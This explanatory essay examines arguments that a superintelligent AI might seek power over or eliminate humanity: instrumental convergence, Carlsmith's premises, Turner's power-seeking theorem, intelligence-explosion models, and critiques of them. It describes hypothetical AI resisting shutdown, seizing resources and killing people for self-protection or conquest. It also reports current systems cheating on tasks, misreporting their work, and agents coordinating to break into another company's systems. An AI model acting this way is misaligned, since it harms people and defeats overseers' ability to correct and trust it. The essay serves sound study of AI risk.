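# Would superintelligent AI have reason to eliminate humanity, and how dangerous is the period in which people hold powerful AI?

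## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system, or group of systems, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. One concern is whether such systems would have reason to kill humanity or push it aside, and under what conditions. Another is that, well before any AI acts on its own aims, a government, a company or a new kind of organisation run largely by AI could use the technology to dominate everyone else. Some writers think this second danger is the greater, or at least the earlier.

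The questions belong together because they share most of their premises. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build advanced enough AI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough military and economic superiority to overpower all rivals with little loss to itself. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, and then to die out or be permanently disempowered. Both camps expect fast progress and enormous power, but they disagree about whether the operators of a superintelligence could control it. The outcome would depend on what the operators want if they could, and on the machine's own goals if they couldn't. Adherents of the third, the replacement doctrine, think AI will do a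 great deal of human work without giving anyone a weapon that rivals can't counter or ending civilisation. They can set aside most of both questions and worry instead about unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation.

One danger can also lead to the other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would push both to skimp on safety. The winner might end up ruling the other states, but if it lost control of its superintelligence, the AI might rule instead.

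Someone can worry about what people will do with powerful AI while rejecting the idea that a superintelligent AI would eliminate humanity. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned that people could lose control of self-improving machines. The progressive news site Common Dreams quoted a reply from the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein: "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists." She added that no superintelligence is coming. Her concern doesn't depend on one, since governments and companies can already use AI for mass surveillance and automated warfare.

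### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | An AI system, or a group of them, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task | A system that outdoes the best chemist, the best general and the best trial lawyer, each at their own work |
| Misaligned AI | AI whose goals or behaviour differ, slightly or totally, from what its developers intended | A programming assistant that deletes the tests its code fails |
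| Final goal | What an agent wants for its own sake | A climber's wish to stand on the summit |
| Instrumental goal | What an agent wants only as a means | The same climber's wish for rope |
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over human affairs | The systems that run the army, the banks and the power grid stop taking orders, and nobody can switch them off |
| Disempowerment | Humanity permanently loses control over its future, whether or not people survive | People live in comfort, but no vote, strike or court ruling ever again changes anything that matters |
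| Extinction | Every human dies | An engineered virus leaves no survivors |
| Misuse | People do harm through AI that does what they ask | A gang asks for a program to break into a hospital's computers and gets one that works |
| Transition period | The years in which AI is powerful enough to shift the balance of power but people still direct it | A minister can order an AI system to disable a rival's air defences overnight |

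Superintelligence differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They suggest that a superintelligence might be as much more intelligent than people as people are than frogs or fieldmice. Other writers set the threshold for superintelligence at the combined intelligence of all humanity. There is no agreed test for AGI or superintelligence, so it is hard to check executives' announcements that either is near.

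Takeover does not entail extinction. Suppose that AI systems seized every government and factory on Earth but left people on the land with food and medicine, much as people leave elephants in a reserve. Nobody would have died, but the takeover would be complete, and people would be disempowered because they would live at the discretion of something they could not overrule. Writers often blur this distinction. The "extinction doctrine" of Amadori and colleagues covers permanent disempowerment as well as death. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as saying that "most people could die" when he spoke in September 2026 of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That would be an unprecedented horror, but it would still fall short of extinction.

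Misuse does not require misaligned AI. Suppose a country's military drones carry out any order from the defence ministry, exactly as their developers intended. A general takes over the ministry and orders the drones to surround parliament. They obey without any malfunction, which gives him an advantage because a human army might have refused. If his regime then lasted for ever, nearly everyone would have lost control of the future, though a human being would still control it. Whether that counts as the disempowerment of humanity depends partly on how the term is defined, but it is certainly not an AI takeover.

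### Where the question comes from

The idea that machines might design better machines and so surpass people goes back at least to Alan Turing in 1951 and the statistician I. J. Good in the mid-1960s. The modern argument about motives began with Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced systems of many designs would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources, unless their makers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its present form in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), with two claims that later writers have disputed. The first, orthogonality, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with many different final goals would share some instrumental goals, which they would pursue as means to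 their final ones. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both claims to a wide readership and also considered how a project that reached superintelligence first might come to control the world. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not specify whether the threat came from AI systems themselves or from the people using them. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

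### AI in late 2026

The most striking recent result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after working it out with an internal version of the company's Claude model. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A day later, two bodies from the Lean community certified the proof of the classical hypothesis. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* still advised against calling the result confirmed. Machine checking leaves little room for logical errors, though. The larger gap is in human understanding, since Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the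 end.

In a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang concluded from such progress that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps models from greatly surpassing people in every field. He wrote that the remaining obstacle is know-how, "plumbing and experimentation". This inference is shaky because fields differ in the feedback they give a learning system. Mathematics and programming give quick and certain feedback on whether an attempt has worked, and developers have used it heavily in training. Feedback in biology is slow, and in diplomacy it is neither quick nor certain.

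The newest systems are also uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. OpenAI had presented that predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as the beginning of an "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Elon Musk went further, using the term "super intelligence" loosely when he credited it with the Riemann proof in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduced. Superintelligence remains hypothetical, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, and experts have not agreed that any system qualifies.

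A broad AI lead over humans would matter most in AI research, because it could produce further leads. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) gives the fullest account of how far this research has been automated. Its authors include Hinton and Bengio, the OpenAI scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to Anthropic's figures, which the paper reports, AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development under only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. OpenAI says that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's web summary of the paper.

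The companies made these measurements themselves and have a commercial interest in the results. Chan and colleagues also report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their own work, and that GPT-6 cannot solve some debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers can.

### The intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that packs years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on a version that needs no new hardware. AI systems take over research work, and the enlarged workforce finds better algorithms and training methods. The resulting systems are more capable and cheaper to run, so the workforce grows again. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of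 at least millions of top researchers on the computers it already has, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Roughly, *r* is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Ideas get harder to find, which lowers *r*. Once research is fully automated, each gain in efficiency also enlarges the research workforce. If *r* is below 1, the larger workforce doesn't make up for the growing difficulty, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress holds steady, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates.

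Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes four months. In the simplest model, each later doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Second | 4.8 months | 3.2 months |
| Third | 5.7 months | 2.5 months |
| Fourth | 6.7 months | 2.0 months |

With *r* at 1.5, the pace reaches ten times its starting value after about a year and a half. The starting figure of four months is only an illustration, but the result agrees with that of Chan and colleagues. They take central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from earlier work on three subfields of AI, and conclude that progress could become ten times faster within about 1.5 years, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In this example, software would by then be about a thousand times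 as efficient as at the start. The forecast therefore depends on *r* staying high through a thousandfold improvement, and estimates from limited historical data are weak support for that assumption.

Other things could stop the loop even if *r* is high. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and if the experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that an explosion from software alone is impossible. Nobody knows whether they must grow this way. Some tasks may be hard to automate. A training run can also take three months or more, however clever the staff are. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a central role to this last kind of delay, the time it takes to go once round the loop. It finds that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, although growth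 could still be faster than exponential.

Chan and colleagues accept that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion. They think newer systems are probably approaching it, and cite tentative extrapolations in which AI carries out months-long research projects by mid-2028. They see the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as an early sign of what could go wrong. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests, coordinated with one another and broke into an outside company's systems.

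Their scenario raises both of the opening questions. If people drop out of the research process, they may lose the chance and the skill to notice that a system is misaligned, and such a system could corrupt the training of its successors. Meanwhile, a company or state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and a government that had automated its key functions would need fewer willing people to seize or tighten its hold on power. An explosion would also shorten the transition period, leaving legislatures and courts less time to prepare for either danger. The most extreme loss-of-control outcome they describe is the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, for which they cite other work. Explaining why a system that escaped human control would then eliminate people takes a separate argument, which is still the one about instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom began.

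## Why might a superintelligence with no ill will remove humanity?

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on "The Basic AI Drives", argued that a sufficiently capable robot built only to play chess would fight anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers had taken great care to prevent this. Nobody would have programmed it to survive or to steal. It would do these things because it picks whichever actions lead to the most chess, and it can't play if it is unplugged.

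In this argument, words such as "want" and "goal" are shorthand for a pattern of behaviour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for two decades, defines goal-oriented behaviour in *The Problem* as persistently changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish behaves this way on the board. It replans when its opponent blocks it and never eases off to spare its opponent, and it needs no feelings to do either.

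### From a harmless goal to a conflict

The argument starts with a system that has a final goal. According to the orthogonality thesis, that goal could be almost anything, however intelligent the system is. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the examples of counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island and calculating the digits of pi forever. He thought a machine with a goal like that would be easier to build than one with human values. The goal could also be an ordinary one, and *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of a system whose sole objective is to increase a company's revenue.

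In his version of instrumental convergence, Bostrom claims that some things would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and predicts that many intelligent agents will pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that usefulness alone does not establish this prediction.

The system that calculates pi will find more digits if it keeps running, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Software can copy itself, and Bostrom points out that losing one copy need not matter much as long as something carries on with the same goal. The system therefore has a reason to protect its goal, because it would find fewer digits if its developers retrained it to write poetry. More computers, more electricity, better algorithms and better technology would also help it.

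Even an agent with a modest goal may seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use whatever else it controls to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Every check adds less certainty than the last, but an agent that maximises its chance of success, and loses nothing by using extra resources, has no reason to stop. The argument depends heavily on the agent being a maximiser, since one that settled for 99 per cent confidence would stop when it reached that level.

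People would come into conflict with such a system because they hold the land, power stations and computers, and because they can interfere. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who gets in the way is an obstacle in the same way as a wall. People could also stop the ball by shutting the system down or giving it a new goal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. The AI in his example, which calculates digits of pi, might cooperate with people for years while that yielded the most digits, but it would turn on them once it expected to produce more without them. Its good conduct while it was weak would therefore be poor evidence of how it would act once it became powerful.

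Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that whether intelligent agents seek power depends on how much effort it takes. Plenty of intelligent people have no great wish for power, but that doesn't show that a superintelligence wouldn't seek it. It makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A superintelligence might be able to gain a lot of power with similarly little effort.

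Carlsmith also cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played simulated hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both learned to take control of blocks and ramps. This supports the claim that controlling resources is useful for pursuing other goals. It is weak evidence that AI systems will take resources against their developers' wishes, because Carlsmith notes that the trainers weren't trying to discourage this behavior.

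### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sets out the whole argument as six premises about the world by 2070. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people.
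2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with great effect, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
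6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Premises 1 and 2 concern technology and economics, premises 3 and 4 motive, premise 5 whether anyone could stop the systems, and premise 6 what is worth preserving. Thorstad traces the usual support for both motive premises to instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps agents with many different goals. If this is right, misaligned systems will tend to seek power, and developers will struggle to find useful goals that power wouldn't serve. Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

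Misalignment does not always lead to power-seeking. Carlsmith describes an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A, although its designers meant it to supply town B too. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system isn't breaking into other computers to plan its deliveries better or resisting engineers who come to take it off the grid. Carlsmith allows that training might produce capable planners that never consider seizing power. But to him this looks like "a delicate dance", because such a system would have to keep overlooking a useful option that it was well able to notice.

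### Why the goals might go wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI defended a much more confident version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares summarised it in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He began by saying that AI systems are "grown rather than crafted". Engineers write the process by which data shapes a huge network, but they don't understand the result. If it behaves badly, they can't correct a faulty line of code. They can only train it further or give it new instructions.

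A system that grows in this way may end up with drives that only partly match what its trainers rewarded. Soares's main analogy is the human taste for sweet and fatty food. This taste led our ancestors to eat healthily because healthy food was what was available. Then people invented fast food, which greatly widened the small gap between what they liked and what was good for them. A more capable AI would likewise have more options and could satisfy its drives in ways its developers never saw in training.

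Soares denies that the helpfulness of today's chatbots counts against this. An observer of early humans, he argues, could not have told whether they cared about reproduction itself or only about things that led to it, because the more intelligent ones would have had more surviving children in either case. The observer would have seen no sign that humans would later use birth control. Soares finds chatbots' failures more informative. Chatbots have encouraged users experiencing psychosis, although the same models, when asked, say that one should tell such a person to get some sleep.

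He is right that good behaviour in training fits both hypotheses, but his confidence then rests on theory, a set of odd failures and the comparison with evolution, which is loose in one important respect. Carlsmith, discussing the fear that AI will put people in the position chimpanzees are in now, observes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. Developers can look for a gap between what a system does and what they want, and retrain the system before it gains options that its training didn't prepare it for, as fast food was for humans, though they may not find the gap in time.

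In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that superintelligence will "with high probability" kill everyone if development continues on its present course, though they don't expect the machines to hate anyone. Their *Resources for Chapter 5* makes two central points in reply to more hopeful views: humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and AI is unlikely to care about them even a small amount. If both points are right, people couldn't rely on their usefulness or the AI's concern for them to stay alive.

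### Four reasons for killing

All six of Carlsmith's premises could be true even if humanity survived but lost control of its future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs a separate argument. People live in scattered places and in different circumstances, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. A system that could take control might then kill people for any of four reasons, each of which would stop applying under different conditions.

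| Reason for killing | What would take the reason away |
|---|---|
| People die as a side effect of industry | The system limits its industry for their sake, or moves it elsewhere |
| People can switch the system off or build a rival | They lose the means to do either |
| Killing helps a takeover succeed or last | Resistance becomes too weak to matter |
| The system wants people dead for its own sake | Its final goal changes |

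Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* deals mostly with side effects. Living things contain energy that a machine could burn. The sun offers far more, but a system that captured its whole output would leave the Earth to freeze. An indifferent system could take both, as long as each gave more energy than was used to collect it. Soares answers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by pointing out that the number of horses fell dramatically once there were cars, and that the remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. The post covers only an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Christiano agreed in a reply that development at full speed would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people. But he put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50 per cent than to 99, partly because keeping the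 Earth habitable would take so little of the system's resources.

A machine might also kill to protect itself from interference. An example published in Scientific American is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might get in its way. Soares adds that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. He thinks it would probably be easier for the first system to get rid of them than to protect everything it owns from whatever they built next. That is a guess, and a system able to destroy humanity could probably also remove the threat without killing anyone, by confiscating the advanced chips and guarding the factories that make them. The motive to kill in self-protection would be strongest early on, when the system was only just strong enough to act and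 people could still shut it down.

Killing could also serve conquest. AI Impacts reasons that a system has a reason to destroy people who oppose its goals, because they threaten its ability to achieve them. Killing people might break resistance during the takeover or prevent a revolt afterwards. Human conquerors have usually spared most of the conquered, whom they needed as workers and taxpayers, but a system with enough robots would need neither. Even so, it would gain nothing by killing people who were too weak to resist. If the two sides were more evenly matched, the value of striking first would depend on what each expected the other to do. AI Impacts also describes how people could lose control without any violence, as AI systems gradually accumulate power and resources because they are better at it.

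None of these writers relies on an AI that wants people dead for its own sake. Bostrom explains that such an AI would be surprising because resentment and group loyalty are traits one might expect in a social species that evolved, and an artificial mind need not have them. Most goals one could write down, such as finding digits of pi, don't mention people, and only a malicious developer might have reason to train a system to want them dead. But today's models learn from human writing, including its cruelty, so their motives may be closer to human ones than they looked in 2012. Soares recalls that when Elon Musk's company tried to make its chatbot Grok less "woke", Grok started declaring that it was Hitler. Nobody had intended this, though it doesn't prove that Grok had a lasting goal.

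### How industry alone could kill

Waste heat makes the side effect easy to picture. What follows is arithmetic and not a forecast.

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Energy Institute put world energy consumption in 2023 at about 620 exajoules, an average of roughly 2×10^13 watts. By NASA's figures, each square metre that faces the sun above the atmosphere receives about 1,361 watts. The Earth presents a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres and reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that strikes it, so it absorbs about 1.2×10^17 watts, far more than people use.

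The Earth absorbs 6,000 times as much energy from sunlight as human energy use releases as waste heat, a difference of about 12.6 doublings. If energy use doubled every year, waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight in about 13 years. At 3 per cent annual growth, it would take about 290 years.

The Earth sheds heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. To shed twice as much heat, its absolute temperature would have to be about 19 per cent higher. If the atmosphere otherwise behaved as it does now, the average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to nearly 70°C.

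| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Years, doubling yearly | Years, at 3% growth | Rough warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 8 | 190 | 3°C |
| 10 | 17% | 10 | 230 | 12°C |
| 11 | 34% | 11 | 260 | 22°C |
| 12.6 | 100% | 13 | 290 | 54°C |

The warming figures leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would probably add to the warming. Most people would be in mortal danger well before warming reached the figure in the last row. A human civilisation growing at 3 per cent would have two centuries to notice the problem, and strong reason to stop growing or move its industry into space. A system with no concern for people would lack the main reason people would have to stop, although the heat would also make its machines less efficient.

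The calculation depends on where the energy comes from. Fusion plants and space collectors that beam power down would add heat to the planet. Solar panels on the ground would add much less, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. The fast version also requires factories that can double their output every year for more than a decade, and no economy has come close to that. If AI systems could build such factories and kept them on Earth, they could make the planet uninhabitable without deciding to kill anyone.

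### What the argument assumes

For this argument to hold, the system must have lasting goals. A translation program that aims only to finish the present page gains nothing from owning a power station next year. MIRI expects superintelligence to have lasting goals because long tasks in a surprising world require a system to keep pursuing its goal and replan around obstacles, and because companies want AI that can do such tasks. AI Impacts is less sure that this persistence has to be extreme. A horse, for example, pursues its own aims without zeal, and is plausibly worth much more to its owner than a zealous horse would be.

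A superintelligence must also be powerful enough that seizing things works better than buying or asking for them. Bostrom's strongest claims about resources apply to a superintelligence with no serious rival, and he concedes that competition with others of similar power complicates them in ways nobody fully understands. AI Impacts adds that a superintelligence should be compared with people who have the latest technology, including their own AI systems. One that could easily outwit unaided humans might have a much smaller advantage over people with that help.

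Finally, the system must care so little about people that their survival counts for less than whatever the system gains by disregarding it. It need not be hostile to them. A system's values could also be flawed in a much smaller way. Thorstad imagines one that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea. Such a system would be misaligned, but people would have little to fear from it.

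## Would most goals give it that reason?

The argument depends on a step from "power is useful" to "a superintelligence would take power at humanity's expense". Thorstad divides this step into three claims, each stronger than the one before.

1. Some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
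3. They would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence goes from the first claim to the second. Carlsmith's premises about motive need the third.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. The second and third claims differ in degree. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Most people would probably fail if they tried, but most also find the idea unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of a state, which may seek power without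 obliterating its rivals because it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

Pursuing power also has drawbacks. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Carlsmith's example of the billion-dollar cheque across the street suggests the reply that a superintelligence could gain power easily. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already making assumptions about the agent's desires. That doesn't defeat the reply, because a system that could seize the world's computers in an afternoon would lose only an afternoon's work, which is a small loss for most lasting goals (though not for fetching a quart of milk as soon as possible, one of Gallow's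 examples). But the system would still need to have no objection to the seizure itself, and on that point Thorstad's bank robbery is the better example.

### The power-seeking theorem

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. The best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), models an agent that moves among a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ near 1 is very patient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that collects the most discounted reward.

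They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let *V*(*s*) be the most reward that the agent could collect from state *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) the reward for *s* itself. Then

power of *s* = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where the average covers all the reward functions that the agent might have, weighted by their probability. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, which it can't change. The fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move next door and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two draws.

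A toy case shows what "most" means in the theorem. Suppose a system can choose "off", which leads to one outcome, or "on", which leads to one of three, such as running a factory, writing poetry or counting grains of sand. Four different rewards, say 10, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to an outcome that requires "on". Turner and colleagues call an action optimal for most reward functions if, whichever rewards one starts with, it is optimal under at least as many assignments as the alternative. The best outcome also requires "on" three times in four if each outcome's reward is drawn independently from one continuous distribution, because each outcome is then equally likely to be the best.

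Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version. Roughly, if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal for most reward functions. For a perfectly patient agent, which cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, they prove that optimal policies tend not to settle in any given state. Shutdown is a state the agent can't leave, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

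This is not quite a proof that agents seek power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move gives more power than another, 3/4 against 2/3, yet the move that gives less power is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power, and that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to many decision rules besides optimal ones and to cases where only some reward functions are plausible. Turner still calls it speculation that such agents would take nearly all available resources.

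### What training does to the odds

Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Suppose that each reward in the toy case is a random number between 0 and 1, and that training then adds a bonus *b* to the reward for "off". If *n* outcomes lie beyond "on", the chance that one of them has the highest reward is 1 − *b* − (1 − *b*^(*n*+1))/(*n* + 1).

| Bonus for "off" | Chance that "on" is better, with 3 outcomes beyond it | The same, with 1,000 outcomes beyond it |
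|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

With a bonus of 0.5, the total for "off" exceeds 1 half the time, and then no outcome reachable through "on" can beat it, however many there are. But if training only makes "off" three times as likely to come top as any single alternative, the chance that "on" is better falls to 50 per cent with three alternatives but is still 99.7 per cent with a thousand. The force of the theorem therefore depends on whether training gives a system a general willingness to be switched off or only improves the odds of one outcome among many.

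Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reach the pessimistic answer. They consider all the goals compatible with how an agent behaved in training, and ask what it would do in a new situation. Under simplifying assumptions, *n*/(*n* + 1) of these goals lead it to avoid shutdown, where *n* is the number of lasting states it could reach instead. With three such states, the share is again three-quarters, as if training had made no difference. Their proof swaps the rewards for shutdown and one of the other states, and counts the new goal as equally compatible with training. That is reasonable if the agent learned nothing in training about shutdown in unfamiliar situations. If it learned to accept shutdown in general, many of the swapped goals should not be counted.

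Thorstad objects to using the theorem as an argument for catastrophe. An agent could avoid shutdown without seeking conquest, for example because it wants to keep running in order to save the whales. If it already intended to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would make it harder to stop, but the theorem doesn't show that it would have that intention.

His next objection is that the result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the toy case, splitting "off" into nine slightly different ways of being off would cut the figure from three in four to three in twelve, without making a machine any safer. If a sensible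 agent would treat all of Dreamland much like a single "off" state, we can learn little from counting states about whether it would accept shutdown.

Finally, Thorstad argues that shuffled values needn't be values that the agent could easily have had. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Because there are many ways to harm her, such as robbery and blackmail, most shuffles of his values would favour one of them, but this doesn't make him any more likely to harm her. The argument is persuasive for someone whose upbringing gave him decent values. For an AI system, it works only if training shapes values about as reliably as a decent upbringing does, which people worried about misalignment doubt.

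### Agents with random goals

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence would have desires and that, unless its designers took care, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. Even then, in a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is seizing a power station. This is because Gallow lets the agent care about how things come about. Calculating pi on stolen computers and calculating it on its own computers are different outcomes, and a random set of desires may rank either one higher.

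He does find three biases, which he calls "grains of truth" in the convergence thesis. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. In his illustration, an agent chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, rather than a third each.

Another bias favors choices that leave more choices open later. Gallow imagines an agent that can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With four prizes, this is the toy case again, and waiting is better three times in four.

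The third is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose that an agent can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that will make it choose *a*. If it keeps them, it can have the better of two outcomes, and if it changes them, it gets only one. If the values of these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. One reply, quoted in a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, is that developers will plausibly build systems that want to preserve their preferences anyway, since people are roughly like that and current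 AI systems seem to be a bit like that too.

None of Gallow's biases leads directly to extinction. Killing everyone might leave more to chance, because people could fight back in unpredictable ways. A world without people might also offer an agent fewer choices, since dealing with others forces it to make decisions. Nor is a bias towards more choices a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an agent with randomly chosen goals tends to favour it. Gallow also points out that a bias can make a choice more likely without making it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion may pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they still hardly ever pick 500,000,000.

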